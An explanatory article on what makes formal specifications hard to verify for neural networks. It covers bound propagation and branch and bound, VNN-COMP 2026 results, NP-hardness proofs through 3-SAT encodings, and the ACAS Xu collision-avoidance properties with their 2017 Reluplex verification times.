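# What makes formal specifications hard to verify for neural networks

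## What a specification is and how a verifier checks it

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network has a stated property for every input in some region, not just the inputs someone has tried. At the 2026 competition for verification tools, only two tools proved any stability property of a drone-control network with 275 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The winning tool proved every property in the benchmark for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

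Network size cannot explain a gap in that direction. The likely explanation is the property being checked, so this section describes what a property is and how a verifier checks it.

### Specifications and counterexamples

A specification, or property, pairs a condition on a network's inputs with a condition on its outputs. The network satisfies it if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. Johnson (2025), in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, describes this in terms of sets, where the network must map every point in a specified subset of the input space into a specified subset of the output space. The input subset, called the input region, is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input.

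Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other specification. For a photograph that a classifier correctly labels as a stop sign, the input region is the set of all images whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most some small radius. The output condition is that "stop sign" still gets the highest score. Other specifications are not tied to a particular example, such as one requiring a network that steers a vehicle to keep its commands within safe limits across a range of speeds and positions.

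No finite number of tests can prove a claim about a whole region, so verifiers search for an input that violates it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) expresses both the claim and the search in logic. The claim is ∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)), where f is the network, X is the region and ψ is the output condition. The search query is ∃x ∈ X: ¬ψ(f(x)). Logic solvers have long answered queries of this kind, and the field uses their terms. If a violating input exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT), the input is a counterexample, and the tool has falsified the specification. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the tool has verified the specification.

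VNN-LIB, the standard language for the specification files that tools read, follows the same convention, so a file describes a counterexample to the desired property. A sample query in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets limits for ten inputs and then adds the line "Y0 ≤ Y1". An UNSAT answer proves that output Y0 always exceeds output Y1 within those limits. For a classifier, the negated condition is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each stating that a particular other class scores at least as high as the right one. Version 2.0 of the language, from 2026, also covers specifications that involve several networks or several runs of one network.

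Checking a specification often reduces to finding the minimum of a single output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that a tool can merge a linear output condition into the network's last layer. The property then holds if the new output is at or above zero everywhere in the region, so the minimum of that output gives the exact answer. This minimum is the margin, which measures how far the network stays from violating the property at the worst point of the region. For a classifier, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, take the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival, and call the network robust exactly when the minimum of this difference over the region is positive. Computing the margin exactly takes a lot of computation, but any guaranteed lower bound above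 zero is enough to prove the property.

### Bounding a network of two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand is enough to show where such bounds come from:

h(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

ReLU is an activation function that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Below x = −0.5, both ReLUs output zero, so h is 0. Between −0.5 and 0.5, only the left-hand ReLU is active, and h rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Above 0.5, both are active, x cancels, and h stays at 1. The true maximum of h is therefore 1, so the specification "h is at most t" has a margin of t − 1.

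Interval arithmetic is the way to bound h that takes the least computation. Since x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, ReLU(x + 0.5) lies between 0 and 1.5. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. These ranges allow a difference of at most 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. This upper bound is valid but too high, because ReLU(x + 0.5) reaches 1.5 only at x = 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero only for x up to 0.5, so no single x gives both values. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two neurons share an input. Troxell and colleagues include this pattern, pairs of ReLUs that take the same number as input, in the networks they build to be hard for verifiers.

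The error is 0.5 with two neurons, and it compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested three networks that classify digits, each with 256 neurons per layer. To save memory, they had a tool use intervals for some inner neurons, then compared the results with the tool's ordinary bounds. The two-layer network had no neurons that needed intervals, and the bounds agreed to within a ten-millionth. The lower bound was off by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six.

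The ordinary bounds in that comparison were linear. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the method that the 2026 winner still builds on. CROWN keeps track of x by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of numbers. If a neuron's input stays positive throughout the region, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and if the input stays negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so neither case needs an approximation. A neuron whose input can take both signs within the region is called unstable. The tool replaces its ReLU with a relaxation, which consists of one line above the ReLU and one below it over the relevant range.

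Suppose the input z of an unstable neuron ranges from l (negative) to u (positive). The tightest upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and has the formula u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, though some slopes give better bounds than others.

Both neurons of h are unstable. The tool starts from the output and works back, and the sign in front of each ReLU determines which line goes in. ReLU(x + 0.5) enters with a plus, so an upper bound on h needs its upper line, which is 0.75x + 0.75. ReLU(x − 0.5) enters with a minus, so it needs its lower line, α(x − 0.5). Together:

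h(x) ≤ (0.75 − α)x + 0.75 + 0.5α.

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its maximum on [−1, 1] is at an endpoint and equals |0.75 − α| + 0.75 + 0.5α. This is 1.5 for both α = 0 and α = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.75, the x terms cancel and the bound falls to 1.125.

Verifiers choose the slope of the lower line in different ways. Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN, gave it the same slope as the upper line, which on h means α = 0.25 and a bound of 1.375. CROWN let the two slopes differ, and Zhang and colleagues measured improvements of up to 26% over Fast-Lin. DeepPoly, a close relative, picks 0 or 1 by a rule of thumb, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains. The newer α-CROWN trains each slope. It computes the bound, finds which direction of change in the slope would tighten it, takes a small step that way and repeats.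 Each step requires another full pass through the network. On h, the slope moves toward 0.75 whether it starts at 0 or 1.

No slope does better than 1.125 here, because the excess comes from the upper line, which is already the tightest available. At x = 0.5 that line is at 1.125, while the true ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero. Xu and colleagues point out that, in general, for given limits on each neuron's input, the best slopes give the same answer as a linear programming solver working on the relaxed problem. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes such bounds as a few orders of magnitude faster to compute than linear programming, because they run well on graphics processors. In deeper networks, the limits l and u for each inner neuron are computed from earlier bounds, so loose bounds in the early layers lead to wide relaxations in later ones.

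### Splitting

When the bound does not prove the specification, the verifier can use branch and bound. It splits the undecided problem into smaller ones, computes a bound for each, and takes the worst of these as the bound for the whole problem.

One way is to split on a neuron, here ReLU(x + 0.5), and treat the two signs of its input separately. If x + 0.5 is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and h cannot exceed 0. If it is positive, the ReLU equals x + 0.5 exactly, so it needs no upper line and adds no excess. Setting α = 1 for the other neuron then gives h ≤ (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1. The larger of the two bounds is 1, which is the true maximum of h.

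The other way is to split on the input. Cutting [−1, 1] at zero also gives a bound of 1. On the left half, ReLU(x − 0.5) is always zero and the upper line for the other neuron never exceeds 0.5. On the right half, x + 0.5 is always positive, and the calculation is the same as before. With many inputs, the tool has to choose which one to cut. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool usually chooses. It multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the current linear bound, and cuts the input with the largest product. A graphics processor can then bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

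With this, four specifications that differ in nothing but a threshold call for four different amounts of work.

| Specification on [−1, 1] | Margin | What settles it | Value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is at most 1.6 | 0.6 | intervals | upper bound 1.5 |
| h is at most 1.2 | 0.2 | linear bounds with α = 0.75 | upper bound 1.125 |
| h is at most 1.05 | 0.05 | linear bounds and one split | upper bound 1 |
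| h is at most 0.95 | −0.05 | a counterexample | h(0.5) = 1 |

Every row uses the same network and region. A method succeeds when its error is smaller than the margin. The error is 0.5 for intervals, 0.125 for linear bounds and zero after a split.

Which row applies is not known in advance. Li and colleagues describe a common order of work. The tool first tries to falsify the specification by following the network's gradient from many starting points towards a violation. For "h is at most 0.95", a search from x = 0 soon finds a violation, but one from x = −0.8 makes no progress because the gradient there is zero, which is why the tool uses many starting points. If the search fails, the tool computes bounds once, without splitting. It begins to branch only if those bounds are inconclusive, and it keeps searching the smaller pieces for violations.

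A tool that stops after the single pass of bounds is an incomplete verifier. Its proofs are as valid as a complete verifier's, but it may have to return "unknown". A complete verifier would always reach an answer given unlimited time. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with linear bounds alone is incomplete, because it can fail to rule out impossible cases. Suppose a tool splits both neurons of h, which makes four cases. In one of them x + 0.5 is negative and x − 0.5 is positive, which no number can satisfy. A tool that doesn't rule this case out will compute h = 0 − (x − 0.5) over the whole region, get an upper bound of 1.5, and never prove "at most 1.2" along that branch. Xu and colleagues use a linear programming solver to rule out impossible cases, but only when necessary. *Beta-CROWN* instead includes the split conditions when it computes the bounds.

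The 2026 competition gives an indication of how much splitting helps, because one entry, SuperSimple, did not use it. Its author built it as a baseline, using only a gradient attack and optimised linear bounds. On the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982. Most counterexamples seem to take little computation to find, while most proofs seem to require more.

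### What can vary from one specification to the next

Changing the threshold on h changed only the margin. Real specifications also differ in other ways, and the same small network can illustrate the effect of each difference.

The size of the region affects how hard a specification is to verify. If the region widens from [−1, 1] to [−10, 10], the true maximum of h is still 1, but the upper line over ReLU(x + 0.5) has to span a range ten times as long, and the best linear bound rises from 1.125 to about 5.5. The specification "at most 1.2" still holds by the same margin, but the verifier now needs a split to prove it. If the region shrinks to [0.6, 1], both neurons are stable and the linear bound is exact.

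How long verification takes also depends on the number of free inputs, which are the inputs the specification allows to vary. There can be far fewer of them than the network has inputs, as when a robustness property lets three pixels change and holds the rest fixed. The number matters most when the verifier splits on inputs. Halving the range of every free input once gives 2 boxes for one input, 32 for five, and a 925-digit number of boxes for the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph. Xu and colleagues therefore dismiss input splitting for images of that size and split on unstable neurons instead. The number of unstable neurons can also be large, and it depends on the network's weights as well as the region, which is one reason why architecture and training also affect how long verification takes.

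The structure of the output condition can force a split even when the margin is large. If several conditions must all hold, the tool can prove them one at a time. If at least one must hold, the tool may have to split the region. For example, a verifier handles "if x is negative, then h is at most 0.6" as "x ≥ 0 or h ≤ 0.6". This is true, but neither half is true on all of [−1, 1]. The tool has to cut the region at zero and prove h ≤ 0.6 on the left. On the right, x ≥ 0 already holds. Li and colleagues treat alternatives this way, requiring only one condition to hold on each piece of the region, which can differ between pieces.

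Finally, a specification may compare several runs of a network. For example, "h never decreases as x increases" compares the outputs of h at two inputs, x and a larger x′. Such properties are relational, and some authors call them hyperproperties. To check this one, the tool must handle two free inputs and four ReLUs instead of one input and two ReLUs. It must also track how the two runs are related, because bounding them separately shows only that each output lies between 0 and 1, which isn't enough to prove the property.

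### How the competition scores an answer

Much of the evidence on what makes specifications hard to verify comes from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which under the rules should total no more than six hours, enough for six one-hour instances or a hundred of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost.

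A correct answer scores 10 points, whether the tool verified the specification or falsified it. Running out of time, crashing or answering "unknown" scores nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels fifteen correct ones. On a 2026 benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, the overall winner answered 59 of 60 instances correctly and one wrongly, and finished behind a tool that answered 53 with no errors. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others receive a proportional share, so a benchmark of 12 instances has the same weight as one of 1,080.

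Nobody knows the right answer to most instances beforehand, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property with hardly any margin while another "refuted" it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, the input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output meets the counterexample condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against tools that reported a proof.

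There is no comparable check for UNSAT answers. Tools do not have to submit proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe proofs as a longer-term goal. A false claim of verification is therefore detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark's creator built in a known answer. In competition results, "verified" means that a tool claimed to have proved the property and nobody contradicted it.

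The time limits also affect comparisons between benchmarks. The 80 stability instances for the 275-parameter network shared 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds each, while the 18 instances for VGGNet16 had 20 minutes each on average. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 instances and none of the stability properties. The results don't show how many stability properties it would have proved with 20 minutes for each.

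## Logic puzzles and lattice networks: what worst-case theory says about size

Competition results depend on time limits, hardware and the skill of each tool's developers. Complexity theory leaves these out and describes how the number of steps must grow as a problem gets larger, whatever the algorithm. If doubling the problem's size multiplies the work by a fixed factor, such as 8, the growth is polynomial, and computer scientists usually call the problem tractable. If adding one item doubles the work, the growth is exponential, and adding thirty items multiplies the work by about a billion.

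The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a specification has a counterexample is such a question. The counterexample is the certificate, and checking it takes one run of the network, though finding it may take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a computer can quickly translate every problem in NP into it, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A problem that is NP-hard and also in NP is NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe, without proof, that none exists.

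To prove a property, a verifier needs the answer "no", and nobody knows of a certificate for "no" that is always short.

### A formula written as neurons

The usual way to show that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. For neural networks that problem is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each join three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. Katz, Barrett and colleagues published a translation into ReLU networks in 2017, in *Reluplex*. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. Their example has four variables and three clauses:

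(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. In the simplest version of the translation, each clause becomes a single neuron.

| Clause | Neuron | When the clause is false |
|---|---|---|
| X0 or X1 or X2 | ReLU(1 − x0 − x1 − x2) | all three are false |
| not X0 or X1 or not X2 | ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1) | X0 and X2 are true, X1 is false |
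| not X1 or X2 or X3 | ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) | X1 is true, X2 and X3 are false |

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, a clause neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. But the inputs can also take values in between, which have no meaning in the formula, so the network needs a second group of neurons to rule them out. For each variable x, these neurons compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance of x from ½. As x ranges from 0 to 1, this distance reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. The output y is the sum of the four distances minus the sum of the three clause neurons.

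The distances add up to 2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the clause neurons can only lower the total. So y reaches 2 exactly when the inputs encode truth values that satisfy the formula. The specification "y is below 2 whenever all four inputs lie between 0 and 1" therefore has a counterexample if and only if the formula can be made true. Here, making X1 and X2 true and the others false satisfies the formula and gives the input (0, 1, 1, 0), where y = 2. Making everything false gives y = 1, because the first clause fails.

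This network has 11 ReLUs, and in general a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m. Such a network is quick to build, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for specifications that only set limits on individual inputs and outputs. With more layers, it stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

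The gap in the original proof was that it allowed inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude them by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for a small ε, to be between 0 and ε, but Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets that requirement. Setting all the inputs to ½ would then have satisfied any formula, because the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and a clause needs only 1. Katz and colleagues fixed this in a later version.

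The original proof had a second gap, in its argument that verification is in NP. A counterexample can serve as a certificate only if it can be short, and the proof did not explain why some counterexample should have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a certificate that lists whether each ReLU is active. Fixing these states makes the network linear, so linear programming can find a suitable input, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. This also bounds the number of digits a counterexample needs. It follows too that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time however large the rest of the network is.

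The point where every input is ½ is also a problem for verifiers. The linear bounds from the previous section replace each pair of distance neurons with the constant ½, which is the best upper line available. At the midpoint, each clause neuron receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so its lower line is at or below zero there and does not reduce the upper bound on y. That bound therefore never falls below the threshold n/2, whether or not the formula can be made true, and the verifier has to split. Splitting on the neuron ReLU(x1 − ½) means assuming that x1 is above or below ½, which amounts to guessing whether X1 is true.

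When no truth values satisfy the formula, y is always at least 1 below the threshold. A small margin therefore doesn't explain why a single pass of linear bounds cannot prove the property for any formula. To see why the margin is at least 1, take any input and round each value to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause is false for the rounded values. If rounding moved that clause's three inputs by a total of D, the distance neurons lower y by at least D, and the clause neuron's output lowers it by at least another 1 − D.

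### Holding the number of inputs fixed

In this translation, a formula with more variables produces a network with more inputs and more neurons. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) separated the two by fixing the number of inputs and letting only the number of neurons grow.

Take a network with one hidden layer. Each ReLU switches on along a flat boundary in the input space, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. Together, the boundaries cut the input region into cells. Within a cell no ReLU changes state, so the network is linear there and linear programming can check the specification. The work depends mainly on the number of cells. For N boundaries and n inputs, this is at most

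C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n),

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N. The two-neuron network h from the previous section has one input and two boundaries, which make three cells. With two inputs, 100 neurons make at most 5,051 cells and 1,000 neurons about half a million. With ten inputs, 100 neurons can make 19 trillion.

For a fixed number of inputs, this growth is polynomial in the number of neurons. Ferlez and Shoukry prove a running time that contains the factor N^(n+2), for N neurons and n inputs, multiplied by the time to solve a linear program. Doubling the neurons raises that factor 16-fold with two inputs and 4,096-fold with ten. The result is compatible with NP-hardness because the number of inputs is in the exponent. In the 3-SAT network, the boundaries at x = ½ alone cut the region into 2^n cells, one for each assignment of truth values.

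Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which have many layers but a simple structure. Such a network computes N linear functions of its input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of these functions, and outputs the largest minimum. The ranking of the linear functions from lowest to highest determines every minimum and maximum, and it can change only where two of the functions are equal, so these places are the relevant boundaries. With 64 functions of two inputs, there are 2,016 such lines, which divide the input space into at most about 2 million cells.

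Ferlez and Shoukry add that their theorems bound verification time in terms of the network's size, not the complexity of the function it computes. A lattice network can represent any continuous function made of linear pieces, but each distinct linear function adds to its size. In some deep networks, the number of distinct linear functions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Rewriting one of these as a lattice network would make it exponentially larger, and verification time would be polynomial only in that larger size.

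### One input and four neurons per layer

Depth can make verification hard even with a single input. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues studied networks that take one number between 0 and 1 and have few neurons in each layer, but any number of layers. They proved that verification is NP-complete with four neurons per layer. With one neuron per layer it takes polynomial time, because such a network can only compute a function that never changes direction and has few pieces. The complexity with two or three neurons per layer is still unknown.

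With only one input, the network has to read all the truth values from a single number. Bournez and colleagues store them as digits in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The satisfying assignment from the earlier example (false, true, true, false) becomes 0.3113 in base 4, which is 215/256. The network reads the first digit, multiplies the number by four, subtracts the digit and repeats. A ReLU network can only compute continuous functions, so they leave out the digit 2 to give the digit-reading function an interval over which to rise from 1 to 3. For each clause, the network sets a flag to ¾, goes through the digits and clears the flag at the first variable that makes the clause true. The final output is zero only if the network has cleared every flag. The construction uses three neurons per layer.

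However, most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits and don't encode any truth values. The fourth neuron tests for them. Bournez and colleagues use a function that stretches each of the ranges from ¼ to ½ and from ¾ to 1 over the whole interval, and sends everything else to 1, where it stays. After n rounds, the only numbers that end up at 0 are the 2^n valid encodings. A ReLU network has to replace the function's jumps with steep ramps, which create a few false zeros. These all lie very close to encodings with fewer digits, and another part of the network converts them into valid encodings. The fourth neuron carries the result of the test to the end, where the network adds it to the output.

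The ramps have to be extremely narrow. By the paper's formula, even three clauses and four variables require a width of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has only about a billion values between 0 and 1, so a real computer could test a one-input network on all of them. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, with more digits for each added variable. Under that assumption, it shows that keeping a network narrow is not enough to make it easy to verify.

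### Formulas and lattices in the competition

Two benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026 closely resemble the problems in these theorems. SAT ReLU consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas translated into networks with one hidden layer. According to Ladner and colleagues, the formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, and the networks have between 100 and 35,000 parameters. Each network has the same number of hidden neurons as in Sälzer and Lange's version, but has separate outputs for the formula and the check for in-between inputs. Half of the formulas can be made true, so their specifications have counterexamples, while the verifier should prove the specifications for the rest. The benchmark's creator knew all the answers in advance. Verifiers had about 100 seconds for each instance.

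TLL Verify Bench contains 32 two-level lattice networks, each with two inputs and between 17,000 and 67 million parameters. Each specification requires the output to be above or below a randomly chosen number for all inputs in a square region. The verification tools had about ten minutes per instance, and their answers indicate that 20 of the properties hold and 12 do not.

| Tool | SAT ReLU: verified (of 50) | SAT ReLU: falsified (of 50) | TLL: verified (of 20) | TLL: falsified (of 12) |
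|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 19 | 12 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 19 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 13 | 7 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 8 | 12 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 | 12 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 20 | 12 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 3 | 11 |

PyRAT solved every lattice instance, including the largest, yet failed to prove 11 properties of networks with at most 35,000 parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty in these cases, partly because it exaggerates the size of the lattice networks. The largest combine 64 linear functions of two inputs, which can be fully described with 192 numbers. Most of the other weights are zeros, added to write the lattice as an ordinary fully connected network.

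Even with only two inputs, the task was hard for some tools. NNV proved only 8 of the 20 lattice properties in the ten minutes allowed, and n2v proved none. SobolBox's 20 UNSAT answers are not proofs, because it estimates the range of the output by sampling and optimisation. Its author describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They were all correct on this benchmark, probably because good samples can cover a square but not a region with 100 dimensions.

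On SAT ReLU, NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved nothing. This is consistent with how the two tasks differ, since one satisfying assignment shows that a formula is satisfiable, while showing that it is unsatisfiable requires ruling out every assignment. But finding a satisfying assignment is also hard in the worst case, so NP-hardness alone would suggest trouble with both tasks. Many tools still found the counterexamples, including one that relies on sampling, which suggests that these satisfiable formulas are far from the worst case.

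SuperSimple, the baseline tool that never splits, received credit for 31 proofs on SAT ReLU, although no proof is possible without splitting in Sälzer and Lange's version of the network. It also received 14 penalties. Rounding may explain both results. If the computed bound lands exactly on the threshold, a tiny arithmetic error determines whether the tool reports a proof, and it will report one for some formulas that can be made true.

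The four tools with perfect scores show that a worst-case result predicts little about a given set of instances. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The tools needed less than 100 seconds because a good bound or a contradiction rules out vast numbers of assignments at once. NeuralSAT also uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records the cause of each contradiction so the solver can avoid repeating it.

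NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, every verification algorithm will be slow on some sufficiently large instances. It doesn't establish how large or how common those instances are, or whether a network trained to recognise road signs has anything in common with one built from a logical formula. Polynomial-time algorithms can also be too slow to use in practice, as when the exponent includes the number of inputs and the network has ten.

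### Asking for more than one counterexample

All of these results concern the question of whether a counterexample exists. Comparing two runs of a network adds inputs and neurons but doesn't change the form of that question. Other questions about the same network can be harder.

Even a rough estimate of the margin is hard to compute in the worst case. Bournez and colleagues built a narrow network that, given a valid encoding of an assignment, outputs the number of clauses the assignment leaves false. They showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks whose minimum output is 0 from those whose minimum is just under an eighth of the number of clauses. With 800 clauses, that means distinguishing a minimum of 0 from one of nearly 100. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee an easy proof.

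The number of inputs that violate the specification also matters to anyone who wants to know how often a system will fail. The three-clause formula above has 16 possible assignments. Each clause rules out two of them and no two clauses rule out the same one, so 10 assignments satisfy the formula, and the network has 10 counterexamples. A verifier can stop after finding the first counterexample, but to count them all it has to account for all 16 assignments. Counting problems of this kind form the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). They are at least as hard as the yes-or-no versions, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero.

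Bournez and colleagues proved that counting the zeros of a ReLU network is #P-complete at width three when inputs are restricted to valid encodings. Deciding whether more than half of the encodings are zeros is complete for the related class PP. It is not known whether either result extends to inputs that can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Their method for correcting false zeros can map several inputs to the same assignment, so the number of zeros no longer matches the number of solutions.

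A third kind of question is whether a small set of inputs explains the network's answer, meaning that fixing those inputs settles the answer whatever the other inputs are. In the example, making X1 and X2 true satisfies all three clauses regardless of X0 and X3, and no single variable is enough. The size of the set must be limited, since fixing every input would always work.

The question has the logical form "there is a set such that, for all values of the remaining inputs, the answer stays the same". An ordinary search for a counterexample has only the "there is" part. Adding "for all" after it places the question in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes whose first level contains NP. A proposed answer is then no longer easy to check, because proving that ten particular inputs are enough is itself a complete verification problem. A network with 100 inputs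 has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

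## Aircraft collision avoidance: ten properties of the same small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks, and developers have tested verification tools on them since 2017. The networks all have the same size and shape, so size can't explain why some properties take far longer to verify than others. They were also trained for a practical task, unlike the networks built from logical formulas.

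### The networks and the properties

Each network takes five inputs that describe an encounter between the drone and another aircraft, the intruder. The distance ρ between them is in feet, and their speeds, v_own and v_int, are in feet per second. The angle θ is the direction from the drone to the intruder, and ψ is the intruder's heading, both in radians relative to the drone's heading.

The network outputs one score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

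Two more quantities determine which network the system uses: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. N3,3, for example, is the network for the third advisory (weak right) and the third time (5 seconds). Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) report in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that the developers chose many small networks over a single large one because of hardware constraints, and that this also made verification easier. Splitting the system this way leaves each network with five free inputs instead of seven.

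The ten properties come from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. Four of them show how much the regions and output conditions differ:

| Property | Input region | Condition on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a distant and much slower intruder | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60; any θ and ψ | COC ≤ 1,500 |
| 3: an intruder close ahead and approaching | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | min(WL, WR, SL, SR) < COC |
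| 7: a large vertical separation | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; any θ and ψ; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | min(COC, WL, WR) < min(SL, SR) |
| 9: a nearby intruder, after a "weak right" advisory | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | SL < min(COC, WL, WR, SR) |

Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" (COC) when a collision is close, property 7 forbids strong turns when the aircraft are at very different heights, and property 9 requires a strong left turn. Property 2 has the same input region as property 1, but requires only that COC does not have the highest score.

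A counterexample to property 1 has to satisfy a single inequality. A counterexample to property 3 has to satisfy four at once, because COC must score no higher than each of the other four advisories. A counterexample to property 9 needs only one of the other four advisories to score no higher than SL, so a proof has to rule out four separate cases.

### Verification times in 2017

Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It starts with values for all the neurons that may break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits on that neuron. Delaying splits avoids many of them. Gurobi, a commercial solver, solved only three of eight simpler test queries on these networks within four hours each, and it ran out of time whenever a query required splitting. Reluplex solved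 all eight in at most 93 seconds.

On the ten properties it took much longer. The averages below are per network, and leave out the runs that timed out.

| Property | Outcome in 2017 | Average time | Average number of splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 verified, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours | 37,000 |
| 2 | 1 verified, 35 falsified | 39 minutes (falsified) | 8,100 (falsified) |
| 3 | 42 verified | 11 minutes | 1,240 |
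| 4 | 42 verified | 5 minutes | 570 |
| 5 | 1 verified | 5.4 hours | 59,000 |
| 6 | 1 verified | 50 hours | 548,000 |
| 7 | 1 timeout | – | – |
| 8 | 1 falsified | 11 hours | 117,000 |
| 9 | 1 verified | 28 hours | 227,000 |
| 10 | 1 verified | 5.5 hours | 89,000 |

Property 6, which requires COC for distant intruders, took about 600 times as long as property 4, in which the intruder is close ahead and moving away. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of splits, which was almost a thousand times as high for property 6. Reluplex spent roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per split on both properties and on most of the others.

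### Why some properties needed more splits

Katz and colleagues directly tested one explanation, the size of the region. For one network and five inputs, they checked whether the advisory stays the same when each input changes by at most δ. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 at 0.1. With the same network and output condition, a tenfold increase in the radius made the proof take about 2,400 times as long.

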